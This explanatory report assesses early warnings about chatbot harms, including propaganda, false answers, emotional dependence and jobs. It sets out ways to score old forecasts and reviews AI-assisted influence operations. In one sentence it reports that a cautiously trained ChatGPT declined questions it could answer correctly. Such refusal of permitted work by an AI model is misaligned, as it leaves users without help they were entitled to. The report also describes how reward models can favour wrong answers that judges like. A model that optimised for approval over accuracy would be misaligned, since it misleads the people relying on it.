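# How well early expert warnings anticipated the social harms of chatbots

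## What were the early warnings, and who made them?

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. The chatbots that more than a billion people now use run on language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Between 2019 and 2023, as language models moved from research laboratories into everyday products, engineers who built the models, linguists, security analysts, a psychiatrist, economists and magazine writers published warnings. They foresaw cheap propaganda, confident false answers, unhealthy attachment, delusions and lost jobs. Others, often equally expert, thought the alarm silly or self-serving.

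### From next-word prediction to conversation

A language model calculates how probable each possible next word in a text is. The program adds one of the likelier words and repeats the calculation until it has a sentence or an essay. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the probabilities fit a large body of human writing. This procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at the DeepMind laboratory (2021), gives the example of a model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", which may rate "Leila owns a cat" as likely.

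GPT-2, which the San Francisco company OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on text from 8 million web pages. It could translate and summarise a little, though nobody had trained it to. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) argues that the web is full of people doing those things, so a model that predicts web text well ends up imitating them. OpenAI got a reasonable sample about half the time on well-covered subjects such as Brexit, and the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

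GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported that people struggled to tell several paragraphs of its output from human writing. In June, OpenAI (2020) began to let selected outside developers build products on it, reviewed each product before launch, and promised to cut off anyone who used it for harassment, spam or fake grassroots campaigns.

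GPT-3 was still poor at conversation. A program that continues text may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), a paper from OpenAI, called next-word prediction "only a proxy for what we want these models to do". OpenAI used the paper's method to train ChatGPT, which it released free of charge that November (OpenAI, 2022). People first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model further on those. Trainers then ranked several alternative versions of messages the model had written. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second program, a reward model, that scores replies roughly as the trainers would. Over several rounds, OpenAI adjusted the chatbot to produce replies that score well.

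ChatGPT was trained with a method that rewards answers human judges like, and judges can like a wrong answer. When OpenAI launched it, the company admitted that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". OpenAI had no source of truth for checking replies during the reward stage, and when it trained the model to be more cautious, the model declined questions it could have answered correctly.

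GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says it scored in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored in the bottom tenth. By July 2026 the company was announcing more than a billion active users across its products, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Two months later it reported 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone, according to *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) from ПРАЙМ, a Russian business news agency. Some people are probably counted twice, since OpenAI has acknowledged in its own study that multiple accounts and devices can inflate the number. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* also raises this point.

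The people who wrote warnings in 2019 were thinking of a clumsy text generator that a few specialists could run. Even in 2021, Weidinger and colleagues noted that most chatbots in customer service and health care did not use language models.

### Who gave the warnings

OpenAI started the public argument when its GPT-2 announcement listed four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. Because of these risks, it held back the full model, then released it in stages over nine months. At the end of that period, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that they had monitored forums used by low- and mid-skilled abusers and found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but little action. They had a poor view of state-backed groups, which had the most resources.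 They still expected that someone would eventually build an easy public tool for producing synthetic text in bulk, and that unskilled people would abuse it.

In the most systematic document from a laboratory, Weidinger and colleagues sorted 21 risks into six areas and said whether anyone had yet observed each one.

Academic critics raised different concerns in March 2021, when the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell and the computational linguist Angelina McMillan-Major published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. A stochastic parrot, in their words, is a system "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" with no reference to meaning. They warned that developers were scraping ever more text from forums where women, older people and marginalised groups were barely represented, and that people would mistake the size of the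 datasets for representativeness. Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs at Google over the paper. Mitchell later told VentureBeat that she had felt some urgency because language models were about to take off and there was no literature on their harms to cite.

Security analysts examined the propaganda question in more detail. In *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tested GPT-3 on the tasks of a disinformation campaign and warned that it could make a human propagandist more productive. Warnings from clinicians were few and came late. In a representative 2023 editorial, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis.

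The best-known estimate among economists comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, some of them employed by OpenAI, calculated that about 80 per cent of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected. This measures exposure, the share of a job's tasks that a technology could perform or speed up, and does not translate directly into lost jobs. Surveys show what typical AI researchers thought. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and more than half thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

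Commentators wrote faster and less formally than any of these groups. During the dispute over GPT-2's release, The Gradient's essay *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued for withholding the model on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. In magazine articles at the end of 2022, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, warned of misinformation on a huge scale.

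Some people thought these warnings were overblown, which was also a prediction that could prove wrong. The day after the GPT-2 announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the mood among academic language researchers as largely negative. Many held that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to attract the press. The suspicion had some basis, since calling a product too dangerous to release also advertises how good it is, and OpenAI's announcement ended with a note that it was hiring. Four years later, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) made a more careful sceptical case in a Harvard journal. They argued that misinformation is limited mainly by how many people want it, so making it cheaper to produce would change little.

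### Why the window closes in 2023

Once ChatGPT was free to anyone with a browser, readers could see for themselves that chatbots invent facts. To measure fabrications (false statements that a model presents as fact) for its GPT-4 report, OpenAI could draw on real-world output that people had already complained was inaccurate. In the week the report came out, the four critics held a public event to mark two years since their paper, and Mitchell remarked that "we hit on a lot of the things that are happening now". Gebru said they had missed the poor treatment of the workers who sift toxic text so that companies can train and moderate the models: "That's one thing I didn't see at all".

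The 2023 cutoff for early warnings is approximate. Weidinger and colleagues had already classed false information as an observed problem in 2021, so that part of their list was closer to a description than a prediction. Other harms were still conjecture well into 2023, as in Østergaard's editorial. Extending the cutoff into 2024 or 2025 would credit people for warning of harms that were already in the news.

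### Warnings and forecasts

A warning is a published statement that a harm could or would follow. A forecast is a warning that names an event and a deadline, so it can be judged right or wrong. Nearly all the statements above are warnings, but very few are specific enough to be forecasts.

The GPT-4 report's predictions about programming ability were more specific than its warnings about disinformation. Before training finished, OpenAI's engineers registered predictions of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, based on a curve fitted to smaller models that had used at most a thousandth of the computing power. The predictions were close for most groups of problems, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest ones. On disinformation, OpenAI wrote that "there is risk of GPT-4 being used" to mislead people, and that its testers thought the model could rival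 human propagandists in many domains. It gave no date, quantity or probability, so no later amount of machine-written propaganda, even none, could contradict the statement about risk.

The GPT-3 paper is similarly vague, suggesting that researchers would "eventually" build models consistent and steerable enough to interest malicious actors. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that, for the threat they described, it was "hard to predict exactly when it might occur". Marcus came nearer to a forecast at the end of 2022, when he wrote that the coming year might well bring the first death by chatbot. He named an event and a deadline, though "might well" allowed for the possibility that it wouldn't happen. Some of the early literature did not go as far as a warning. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which came out of a workshop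 of researchers, mostly raises questions, including whether misusing a language model would be cheaper or easier than existing malicious methods.

These researchers wanted developers and governments to be careful. Weidinger and colleagues gave their purpose as "guiding action to resolve any issues that can be identified in advance", and they deliberately left out dangers that depended on abilities several years away. Solaiman and colleagues hoped the slow release of GPT-2 would give the public time to learn to mistrust what it reads. Most of the researchers were not trying to build a track record, so it would be unfair to fault them much for not attaching probabilities to their warnings. Turning those warnings into checkable claims takes some interpretation.

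### The harms in question

The oldest worry is disinformation, which is falsehood spread in order to mislead. Weidinger and colleagues and OpenAI's GPT-4 report both distinguish it from misinformation, which is spread without that intent and includes a chatbot's own errors. The same false sentence can be either, but the two have different causes, and the evidence for them is found in different places. Disinformation often comes from an influence operation, an organised attempt to shift opinion while hiding who is behind it. Weidinger and colleagues described an operator who has a model write hundreds of texts and picks the best. They thought the biggest danger was that invented voices would make a fringe view look popular. The OpenAI team that taught models to follow instructions recognised that this also made the models more useful to propagandists. Judging these warnings requires finding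 out whether such campaigns appeared and whether they changed what people believed or how they voted.

False answers can do harm without anyone intending it. Weidinger and colleagues expected this especially in medicine and law. They argued that a model that is right 99 per cent of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on it heavily and stop checking its answers. OpenAI repeated the point about GPT-4 two years later. If they were right, better models would not be enough to show that the harm had been avoided. That would depend on whether people's trust has grown faster than the models' accuracy, and on how much harm the remaining errors have done.

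Dependence starts from anthropomorphism, which is treating a program as if it had a human mind, feelings or competence. Weidinger and colleagues pointed to earlier experiments in which people responded socially to a human-like chatbot even though they knew it was a machine. They described a hypothetical anxious user asking such a program for therapy, and worried that companies might design applications to be addictive. Emotional reliance goes further than anthropomorphism, because it is an attachment strong enough to displace other people, obligations or wellbeing. The delusions that Østergaard had in mind, and suicide, go further still. Some users have come to these harms, but it is much harder to establish how many, or whether the chatbot caused the harm or was merely in use while it developed.

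The early writers disagreed about jobs more than about anything else. Some expected language models to replace customer-service staff, translators and programmers. Weidinger and colleagues, who were usually among the more worried, judged the risk of widespread unemployment in the short to medium term "relatively low". They were more concerned that the new work would divide into a few well-paid jobs at the frontier and many dull, badly paid ones checking a machine's output. Estimates of how exposed jobs are to language models, such as the one by Eloundou and colleagues, cannot show which view is right, because a worker whose tasks a model speeds up may end up with a pay rise, a duller job or no job.

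## How can an old warning be scored fairly?

Most of the early warnings about chatbots bundle several claims together, and some of those can come true while the rest fail. An older example is acid rain, which people increasingly feared in the 1980s would harm people and nature. The US Congress funded ten years of research, and in 1996 the research programme reported that most forests showed no known damage, but that acid rain had harmed some very sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. Hansen and Tickner classify acid rain as a real risk in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter written for the European Environment Agency, but two books they cite had dismissed it as little or no threat. Each side could cite forests that supported its view, and a single verdict of "true" or "false" would hide how much damage there was.

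### Four marks

It is better to split a warning into four parts and mark each one right, partly right, wrong or cannot yet tell.

- Kind: did the sort of harm the author described happen?
- Mechanism: did it come about in the way the author said it would?
- Size: was it as large as predicted? Within a factor of two counts as right, within a factor of ten as partly right, and anything further out as wrong.
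- Timing: did it arrive by the date given? If it came late, but before the original wait had doubled, the warning is partly right.

The cut-offs are a convention, and readers can disagree about how large a harm a word like "massive" implies. If a warning gives no size or no date, the mark for that item stays blank and does not count as a success.

Suppose a school inspector predicted in January 2021 that half a million pupils would be handing in machine-written essays by the end of 2023, because schools would buy essay-writing software and pupils would abuse it. Suppose also that hardly any pupils were doing so by then, but about 100,000 were by mid-2025, nearly all of them using a free chatbot at home.

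| Mark | The inspector's warning | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Pupils hand in machine-written essays | They did | Right |
| Mechanism | Schools buy the software | Pupils used free chatbots at home | Wrong |
| Size | 500,000 pupils | About 100,000 | Partly right |
| Timing | End of 2023 | Mid-2025 | Partly right |

The inspector could fairly claim to have foreseen what happened. But a ministry that acted on the warning would have restricted what schools buy, which would have changed almost nothing. If only 5,000 pupils had ever done it, the warning would have been a false alarm, even though the inspector was right about the kind of harm. A sceptic who had replied that no more than 5,000 would ever do it is scored on the same scale. With 100,000 pupils doing it, the sceptic's estimate is too low by a factor of twenty.

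A warning can be right about the kind of harm but wrong about its scale. Mad cow disease passed to people and killed some of them, as scientists had feared. But the deaths were relatively few, and the Scientific Alliance, a critic of precautionary regulation, recalls in an opinion piece on Cambridge Network that credible projections had been far higher.

Timing is the easiest mark to be lenient about. In 2023 the annual State of AI Report's *Predictions* forecast that a group would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. The report's team graded the forecast a miss a year later, but it later came true. The team still defends the deadline, arguing that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". On the four-mark scale, such a forecast is right about kind and at best partly right about timing.

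### Scoring a probability

For a forecast with a probability attached there is a more exact tool, the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. A forecast of 90 per cent scores (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, if the event does not happen and 0.01 if it does. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters are compared on their average score over many questions.

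Forecasters get the best expected score under this formula by announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the announcement, and it is smallest when p equals q. With a true belief of 70 per cent, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 90 per cent or hedging to 50 per cent raises it to 0.25. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) makes the same point in its instructions to the AI forecaster: "Both overconfidence and reflexive hedging cost you".

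*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) breaks a good score into calibration and resolution. Calibration means that events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. If 30 per cent of the feared events in a field occur, a person who answers 30 per cent to every question is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21, but their answers give no guidance on which events to fear.

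Most early warnings about chatbots cannot be given a Brier score because they are worded in terms of what "could" happen. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) lists what a question needs before anyone can settle it, including the exact conditions, a date and a source that will decide the answer. The word "could" supplies none of these, and it gives no probability, since even an event with a 2 per cent chance could happen.

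Gary Marcus's warning that a first death by chatbot "might well" happen in 2023 lacks only a probability, which a reader might try to supply. If "might well" means 30 per cent, the forecast scores 0.49 should the event occur. If it means 70 per cent, the score is 0.09. The reader's choice alone accounts for the difference, so the score would measure the reader's judgement as much as Marcus's.

Even when people gave numbers, a good average score on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how to weight forecasters by track record as an unsolved problem for distant events. It also recounts an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, both underestimated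 how fast the scores would rise. That forecasters can expect too little is one reason to score sceptics as strictly as the people who raised the alarm.

### Correctness times difficulty

Researchers who graded the old predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein needed a method that works without probabilities. They gave each prediction 0 for correctness if it was clearly wrong, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it was clearly right. They then rated its difficulty from 1 to 5:

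1. people generally knew it already
2. experts agreed on it
3. it was speculative but followed a trend
4. it went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed
5. it was prescient, with no trend to go on

Multiplying the two gives a score from 0 to 10. Correct warnings score higher on the difficulty scale if they departed from the consensus. A commentator who said in 2023 that chatbots invent facts would score at most 2 points, since that was generally known by then.

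The rubric's weakness is that a wrong prediction scores 0 whether it was cautious or absurd, so the rubric barely discourages wild guesses. A writer who makes ten predictions of difficulty 5 and gets four right totals 40 points, the same as one who repeats expert consensus ten times and is always right. Whether that is fair depends on what the reader wants from a forecaster, but anyone who has to act on the predictions would also want to know the failure rate. The rubric still suits people who made many predictions. A reviewer has applied it to the 2021 scenario by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, and this report covers the results later.

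Difficulty and correctness both depend on how the grader reads the words. Heinlein predicted that one giant electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. The graders first marked this correct, apparently because autopilots and military command systems exist. When a reader objected that Heinlein had meant active control by a central computer, they changed the mark to ambiguous, though the reader still thought the prediction was clearly wrong. Luu, who has also scored futurists, gave the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy of 3 per cent. He found the trend writer John Naisbitt too vague to score, but thought his big picture was probably better than nearly all the others'. So a vague writer can avoid a bad mark but also miss out on credit for being right.

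### Hindsight, selection and missing records

An outcome looks obvious once people know it. For the European Environment Agency's first volume on early warnings, in 2001, each case was to be judged by the "spirit of the times", according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The swine flu scare of 1976 shows why. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. The outbreak fitted three theories then current about how flu returns. A meeting of experts voted unanimously for mass vaccination and the government spent over $100 million, but the epidemic never came.

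The warning turned out to be wrong. Hansen and Tickner argue that it was still reasonable, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. That seems mostly fair, but contrary evidence was available before the programme ended. British researchers had infected six volunteers, of whom four developed only minor symptoms, and an American study of monkeys pointed to mild disease. Judging whether a warning was reasonable at the time means counting the evidence that people overlooked as well as the evidence they relied on. That judgement is separate from the four marks, which record only what happened.

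Selection is harder to see. An author can warn of everything and later quote only the warnings that came true. Weidinger and colleagues listed 21 risks. If each had a one-in-three chance of coming true, an author with no insight could have expected seven correct warnings. A fair score therefore has to cover the whole list, including the items nobody quotes any more.

A collection of cases can have the same fault. Most of the histories in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), such as those of leaded petrol and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, are about correct warnings that were ignored. They show that ignoring a warning can be disastrous, but not how often warnings are right, because the editors mostly picked ones that were.

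A fair way to score early warnings about chatbots is to collect the warnings first and then look up what happened, since starting from known harms leaves out the warnings that came to nothing. Two studies of drug side effects by the British medical officer G. R. Venning show the difference. *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III* (1983) started from 18 important side effects and looked back for the first alert, which was almost always an anecdotal report. Read alone, that study could make anecdotal reports seem more reliable than they are. *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (1982) took every first report published in four medical journals in 1963 and followed each for 18 years, and quite a few came to nothing.

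Some harms are poorly recorded. Loke, Price and colleagues (2006), in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, looked up 63 suspected reactions that doctors had reported in 1997. By 2003 nobody had examined 52 of them in detail, and controlled studies supported only three, but the other 60 were not necessarily false. Venning noted that reports of common conditions are also hard to judge, because some patients would have developed the condition anyway. Women lose hair for many reasons, so three cases among users of the contraceptive pill prove little, and more anecdotes do not help. Doctors first reported heart attacks in pill users in 1963, and the link took 13 years to gain general acceptance.

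ChatGPT has been public for only four years, and the effects of AI on society are spread thinly across many people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it "fundamentally challenging" to describe these effects with high confidence. "Cannot yet tell" is therefore often the right score, but it should not be given to a warning whose stated deadline passed without the predicted harm.

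A warning can also prevent the harm it predicts. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. In 1978 the US government cut the permitted amount and required producers to add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the reaction. Average residues eventually fell to a fifth of their former level. The absence of a disaster after these changes is weak evidence that there was never a danger, though critics later called the episode one of the great unfounded scares. Sometimes prevention makes a warning impossible to test. After doctors linked the antidepressant phenoxypropazine to liver damage, it was withdrawn from the market, so nobody could check the link further.

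Anyone whose prediction fails can claim that precautions prevented the harm, so the claim needs its own evidence. That evidence should show that a specific precaution was taken early enough and on a large enough scale, and that the harm was worse where nobody took it. The claim fails this test for swine flu. Only 40 million of 200 million Americans were vaccinated, and the virus did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, including places the programme never reached. Whether precautions explain the missing wave of machine-written propaganda has to be judged from the evidence on elections.

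### How often alarms prove false in other fields

The figure people quote most often comes from Hansen and Tickner's chapter. They searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases where critics said that regulators had overreacted, and found 88. Only four held up as false alarms: swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease that American farmers prepared for in 1971. The original analysis appeared in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

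Of the others, the researchers judged that 28 were real risks and 32 were unresolved. In 11 cases, no regulator had acted. In seven cases, the critics had defined the risk too narrowly, and in six, regulators had faced a trade-off between two dangers.

Hansen and Tickner found four false positives among 88 cases, or under 5 per cent, but that is not the false-alarm rate for warnings. They counted a case as a false positive only if a regulator had acted and there was at least "high confidence" in later evidence of no harm. They accept that the evidence does not support the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, but they class it as an unregulated alarm because no government restricted the vaccine. Anyone scoring warnings would count it as a clear false alarm.

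Of the 56 cases left after excluding the 32 unresolved ones, 4 were false alarms, or 7 per cent. Counting all eleven unregulated alarms as false too would raise the share to 27 per cent. That would be too harsh, because the eleven include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure women. The true share for these cases is probably in between. The sample is also unusual, because critics of regulation supplied most of the cases.

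Cox (2007) argues in *Regulatory False Positives* that Hansen and colleagues labelled highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating ambiguous statistical associations as known causes or deliberately cautious official assumptions as true values. Under such criteria, even a nonexistent risk can be counted as real. Hansen and Tickner concede that the sorting is partly subjective and that other researchers might reach a different count. They also say that some industries deliberately recruit experts to cast doubt on genuine hazards, which would inflate the number of alleged false alarms. Both sides seem partly right, and the 32 unresolved cases could shift the count substantially in either direction.

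Drug safety gives a firmer number, because Venning began with all the alerts. Of 47 anecdotal reports from 1963, Venning judged 35 clearly correct. Twenty-eight of those had been convincing from the start, because the reaction was immediate, occurred at the injection site, returned when the patient took the drug again, or followed from the drug's known effects. The other 19 reports had no such support, and later research verified only seven. At worst, then, about a quarter of all the alerts were false, but nearly two-thirds of the poorly supported ones were. Venning accepted most of the 28 based on the original argument, so the overall success rate may be slightly too high.

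The percentages for drugs do not apply to chatbots, but the gap between the two groups may. A warning based on a known mechanism or a reproducible effect deserves more trust before the outcome is known than one based on a suggestive story.

### Ranking the evidence for a harm

A few well-documented cases can be enough to show that a warning was right about the kind of harm. Checking whether it was right about the size requires counts of the people harmed and the people exposed. Checking the mechanism requires comparing people who used a chatbot with similar people who did not. The usual kinds of evidence differ in how much of this they can provide, and are listed here from weakest to strongest as proof of cause.

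Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, say that case reports generally count as poor evidence and usually need formal checking, though their title points to exceptions. For a chatbot, the nearest thing to Venning's repeat dose would be a symptom that fades when the person stops using the program and returns when they start again. Incident collections are larger sets of case reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) draws on 1,901 AI incidents and follows a sensible rule of recording only harms that the material shows occurred, not those that were only feared. Even so, a collection of incidents does not show how many users came to no harm.

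A lawsuit can bring out documents that a company would rather keep private, but the complaint is a case report written by one side, and its claims are allegations until a court tests them. After the swine flu vaccination programme, Americans filed more than 4,100 suits. Most blamed the vaccine for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, or for other illnesses including multiple sclerosis and rheumatoid arthritis. The government paid out $83 million. Neither the number of suits nor the size of the payments shows which of those illnesses the vaccine caused.

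Company statistics cover far more people. Only the company can see all the conversations, so it can estimate how common a problem is among its users. But it also decides what to count and whether to publish the results, and its totals can count some people twice, as OpenAI's user numbers probably do.

Surveys let independent researchers reach people, including those who never use a chatbot, a group the *Singapore Consensus* estimates at 6.8 billion. The results depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. It is also hard to tell cause from effect. If heavy users are lonelier, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought it out.

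Record studies use medical, employment or other files kept for another purpose, so they don't depend on people's memories. One such study linked the swine flu vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome by finding one case per 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one per million unvaccinated people. Record studies can also discredit a warning. The scare over the MMR vaccine and autism began in 1998 with a report on 12 children whose parents or doctors recalled when the symptoms had started, and a series of much larger studies found no link. Record studies can still mislead because people who choose a product may differ from those who don't in ways that the files don't record.

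Randomised trials remove that weakness by assigning people at random to use the chatbot or not, so they give the best proof of cause. But they are poor at finding rare harms. At a rate of one case of Guillain-Barré syndrome per 100,000 people, the expected number of cases in a trial that vaccinated 5,000 is 0.05, so the researchers would very probably have reported the vaccine safe. Most trials are also short, and no researcher can assign half of a country's voters or workers to live in a society without chatbots.

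## Did machine-written propaganda sway elections and public debate?

Propaganda was the first harm early writers warned about, and researchers have collected a lot of evidence on it. That evidence measures volume (how much machine-written propaganda exists), exposure (how many people see it) and effect (how far it changes what they believe or how they vote). Volume can grow enormously while exposure barely changes, and millions of people can see a message without changing their minds, so a count of fake accounts cannot show that anybody swayed an election.

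### The model OpenAI held back

The most prominent early warning came from OpenAI in February 2019, when it published only the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. It withheld three larger versions for fear they would be used for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

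During those nine months OpenAI gave outside researchers access to the larger models. A team at Cornell University studied how easily machine-written text fools people, and reported that each increase in model size did less to help the text pass as human. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism examined how extremists might use the model.

OpenAI also watched for misuse. Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential misusers into three tiers by skill and money. The lowest tier covered people with few skills who act out of ideology or curiosity, like the pranksters who goaded Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users, into posting offensive tweets. The middle tier covered people who can program well enough to build a spam tool or a bot that fills forums with fake news. The top tier covered state-backed groups and others with money, expertise and long-term plans.

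The monitors watched public forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns, and found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2. Press coverage had prompted most of this discussion, which had declined by mid-May. The people involved understood little about machine learning. The monitors found no clear cases of people sharing malicious code and only a handful of explicit plans. By mid-May, programmers had connected GPT-2 to Reddit and Discord, where some malicious groups organise, but nobody seemed close to finishing a tool for abuse.

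That is good evidence about amateurs but very weak evidence about governments, which would have little reason to discuss their plans on a public forum. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with language models, and it said it could not devote significant resources to fighting state-backed groups.

The delay also did not stop students elsewhere from rebuilding models like GPT-2, and one group published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer a workable strategy. Seven months later OpenAI began to sell access to GPT-3, a step towards the easy tool for producing text in bulk that they had predicted. In 2022 the company reported that much of the misuse it saw was of kinds it had not expected.

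### Why cheap text looked dangerous

Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues, in their 2021 report for the Georgetown centre, compared GPT-3 with the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 presidential election. They gave the model propaganda tasks such as rewording one message many times or rewriting a news story with a slant. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quoted their conclusion that "no currently existing autonomous system could replace the entirety of the IRA". They were concerned about experienced human operators working with a model. In one test, they had people read five short messages against sanctions on China, which GPT-3 had written and the researchers had selected. The share of respondents who opposed sanctions doubled. The test shows that the text could persuade people who had agreed to read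 it and who saw no reply from the other side, conditions very different from ordinary social media use.

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, January 2023) set out the fullest version of the argument. OpenAI, the Georgetown centre and the Stanford Internet Observatory worked on it together, starting with a workshop of 30 experts in October 2021.

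The argument starts from the cost of writing, and some invented figures show how it works. Suppose a propagandist pays a writer $10 an hour, and the writer produces ten posts an hour, so each post costs a dollar. Now suppose a model drafts the posts for next to nothing, and the writer only reads drafts and keeps the good ones, at 60 an hour. If a quarter of the drafts are usable, the writer gets through 15 good posts an hour, at 67 cents each. If three-quarters are usable, the cost falls to 22 cents. Leaving aside the price of running the model, the machine saves money whenever

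p > h / r

where p is the share of drafts that are usable, h is the number of posts a person can write in an hour and r is the number of drafts a person can review in an hour. In the example the threshold is one in six, so even an unreliable model pays for itself.

Goldstein and colleagues drew several consequences from cheaper text:

- More people and groups could afford to run a campaign, and firms that sell propaganda for hire could undercut their rivals.
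- Expensive tactics would become affordable, above all messages tailored to one reader, and a chatbot could argue with its targets one at a time.
- Operators who knew little of a country's language or culture could write convincingly for its people.
- Platforms would find campaigns harder to detect, because a model words each post afresh and leaves less copied text to search for.

The calculation covers only the writing. If writing takes up a tenth of a campaign's budget and becomes free, the propagandist can buy about 11 per cent more of everything else. Goldstein and colleagues recognised this limit, noting that a propagandist needs a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text and an audience that believes it. Cheaper text does not directly help with the last two. They judged with high confidence that language models would be useful for influence operations, but described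 their more specific scenarios as possibilities, not inevitabilities. They also listed things they did not know, including when easy-to-use tools would reach the public, though ChatGPT had come out six weeks before they published.

Public alarm soon went much further. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's annual survey of leaders and experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. Nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote in elections in 2023 and 2024, and commentators predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon".

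### What propagandists did with chatbots

In 2024, OpenAI began publishing accounts of the influence operations it had shut down. It rates many of them on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, developed to describe how far an operation has spread. The scale runs from 1 to 6. At level 2, an operation posts on several platforms without reaching real communities. At level 3 it has begun to reach them, and at level 4 it has got into the mainstream media.

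| Published | Operation | Reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | No substantial audience | 2 or lower |
| February 2026 | "Trolling Stone", defending an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina | Typical Facebook posts drew fewer than ten reactions; regional news sites ran some articles | Low 4 |
| February 2026 | "No Bell", probably Russian, aimed at Africa | Largest known Facebook page had about 3,000 followers; African news sites ran its articles | Low 4 |
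| February 2026 | "Fish Food", linked to the Russian Rybar network | Tens of thousands of followers on many accounts | High 3 |
| August 2026 | A fake think tank run from Russia | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
| October 2026 | "Bogus Bylines", from Iran | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| October 2026 | "Dark Clark", from Russia, aimed at Latin America | Fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

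The five campaigns described in OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) used the company's models to write comments and articles, invent names for fake accounts, translate text and debug code. They produced more text, with fewer language errors, than their staff could have managed alone. They also generated replies to their own posts to make them look popular. Some operators carelessly published the model's refusal messages.

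OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) reported that the company had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since January, but that total includes abuse other than propaganda. A rising count would also be hard to interpret, because it depends on how hard the company looks for such operations.

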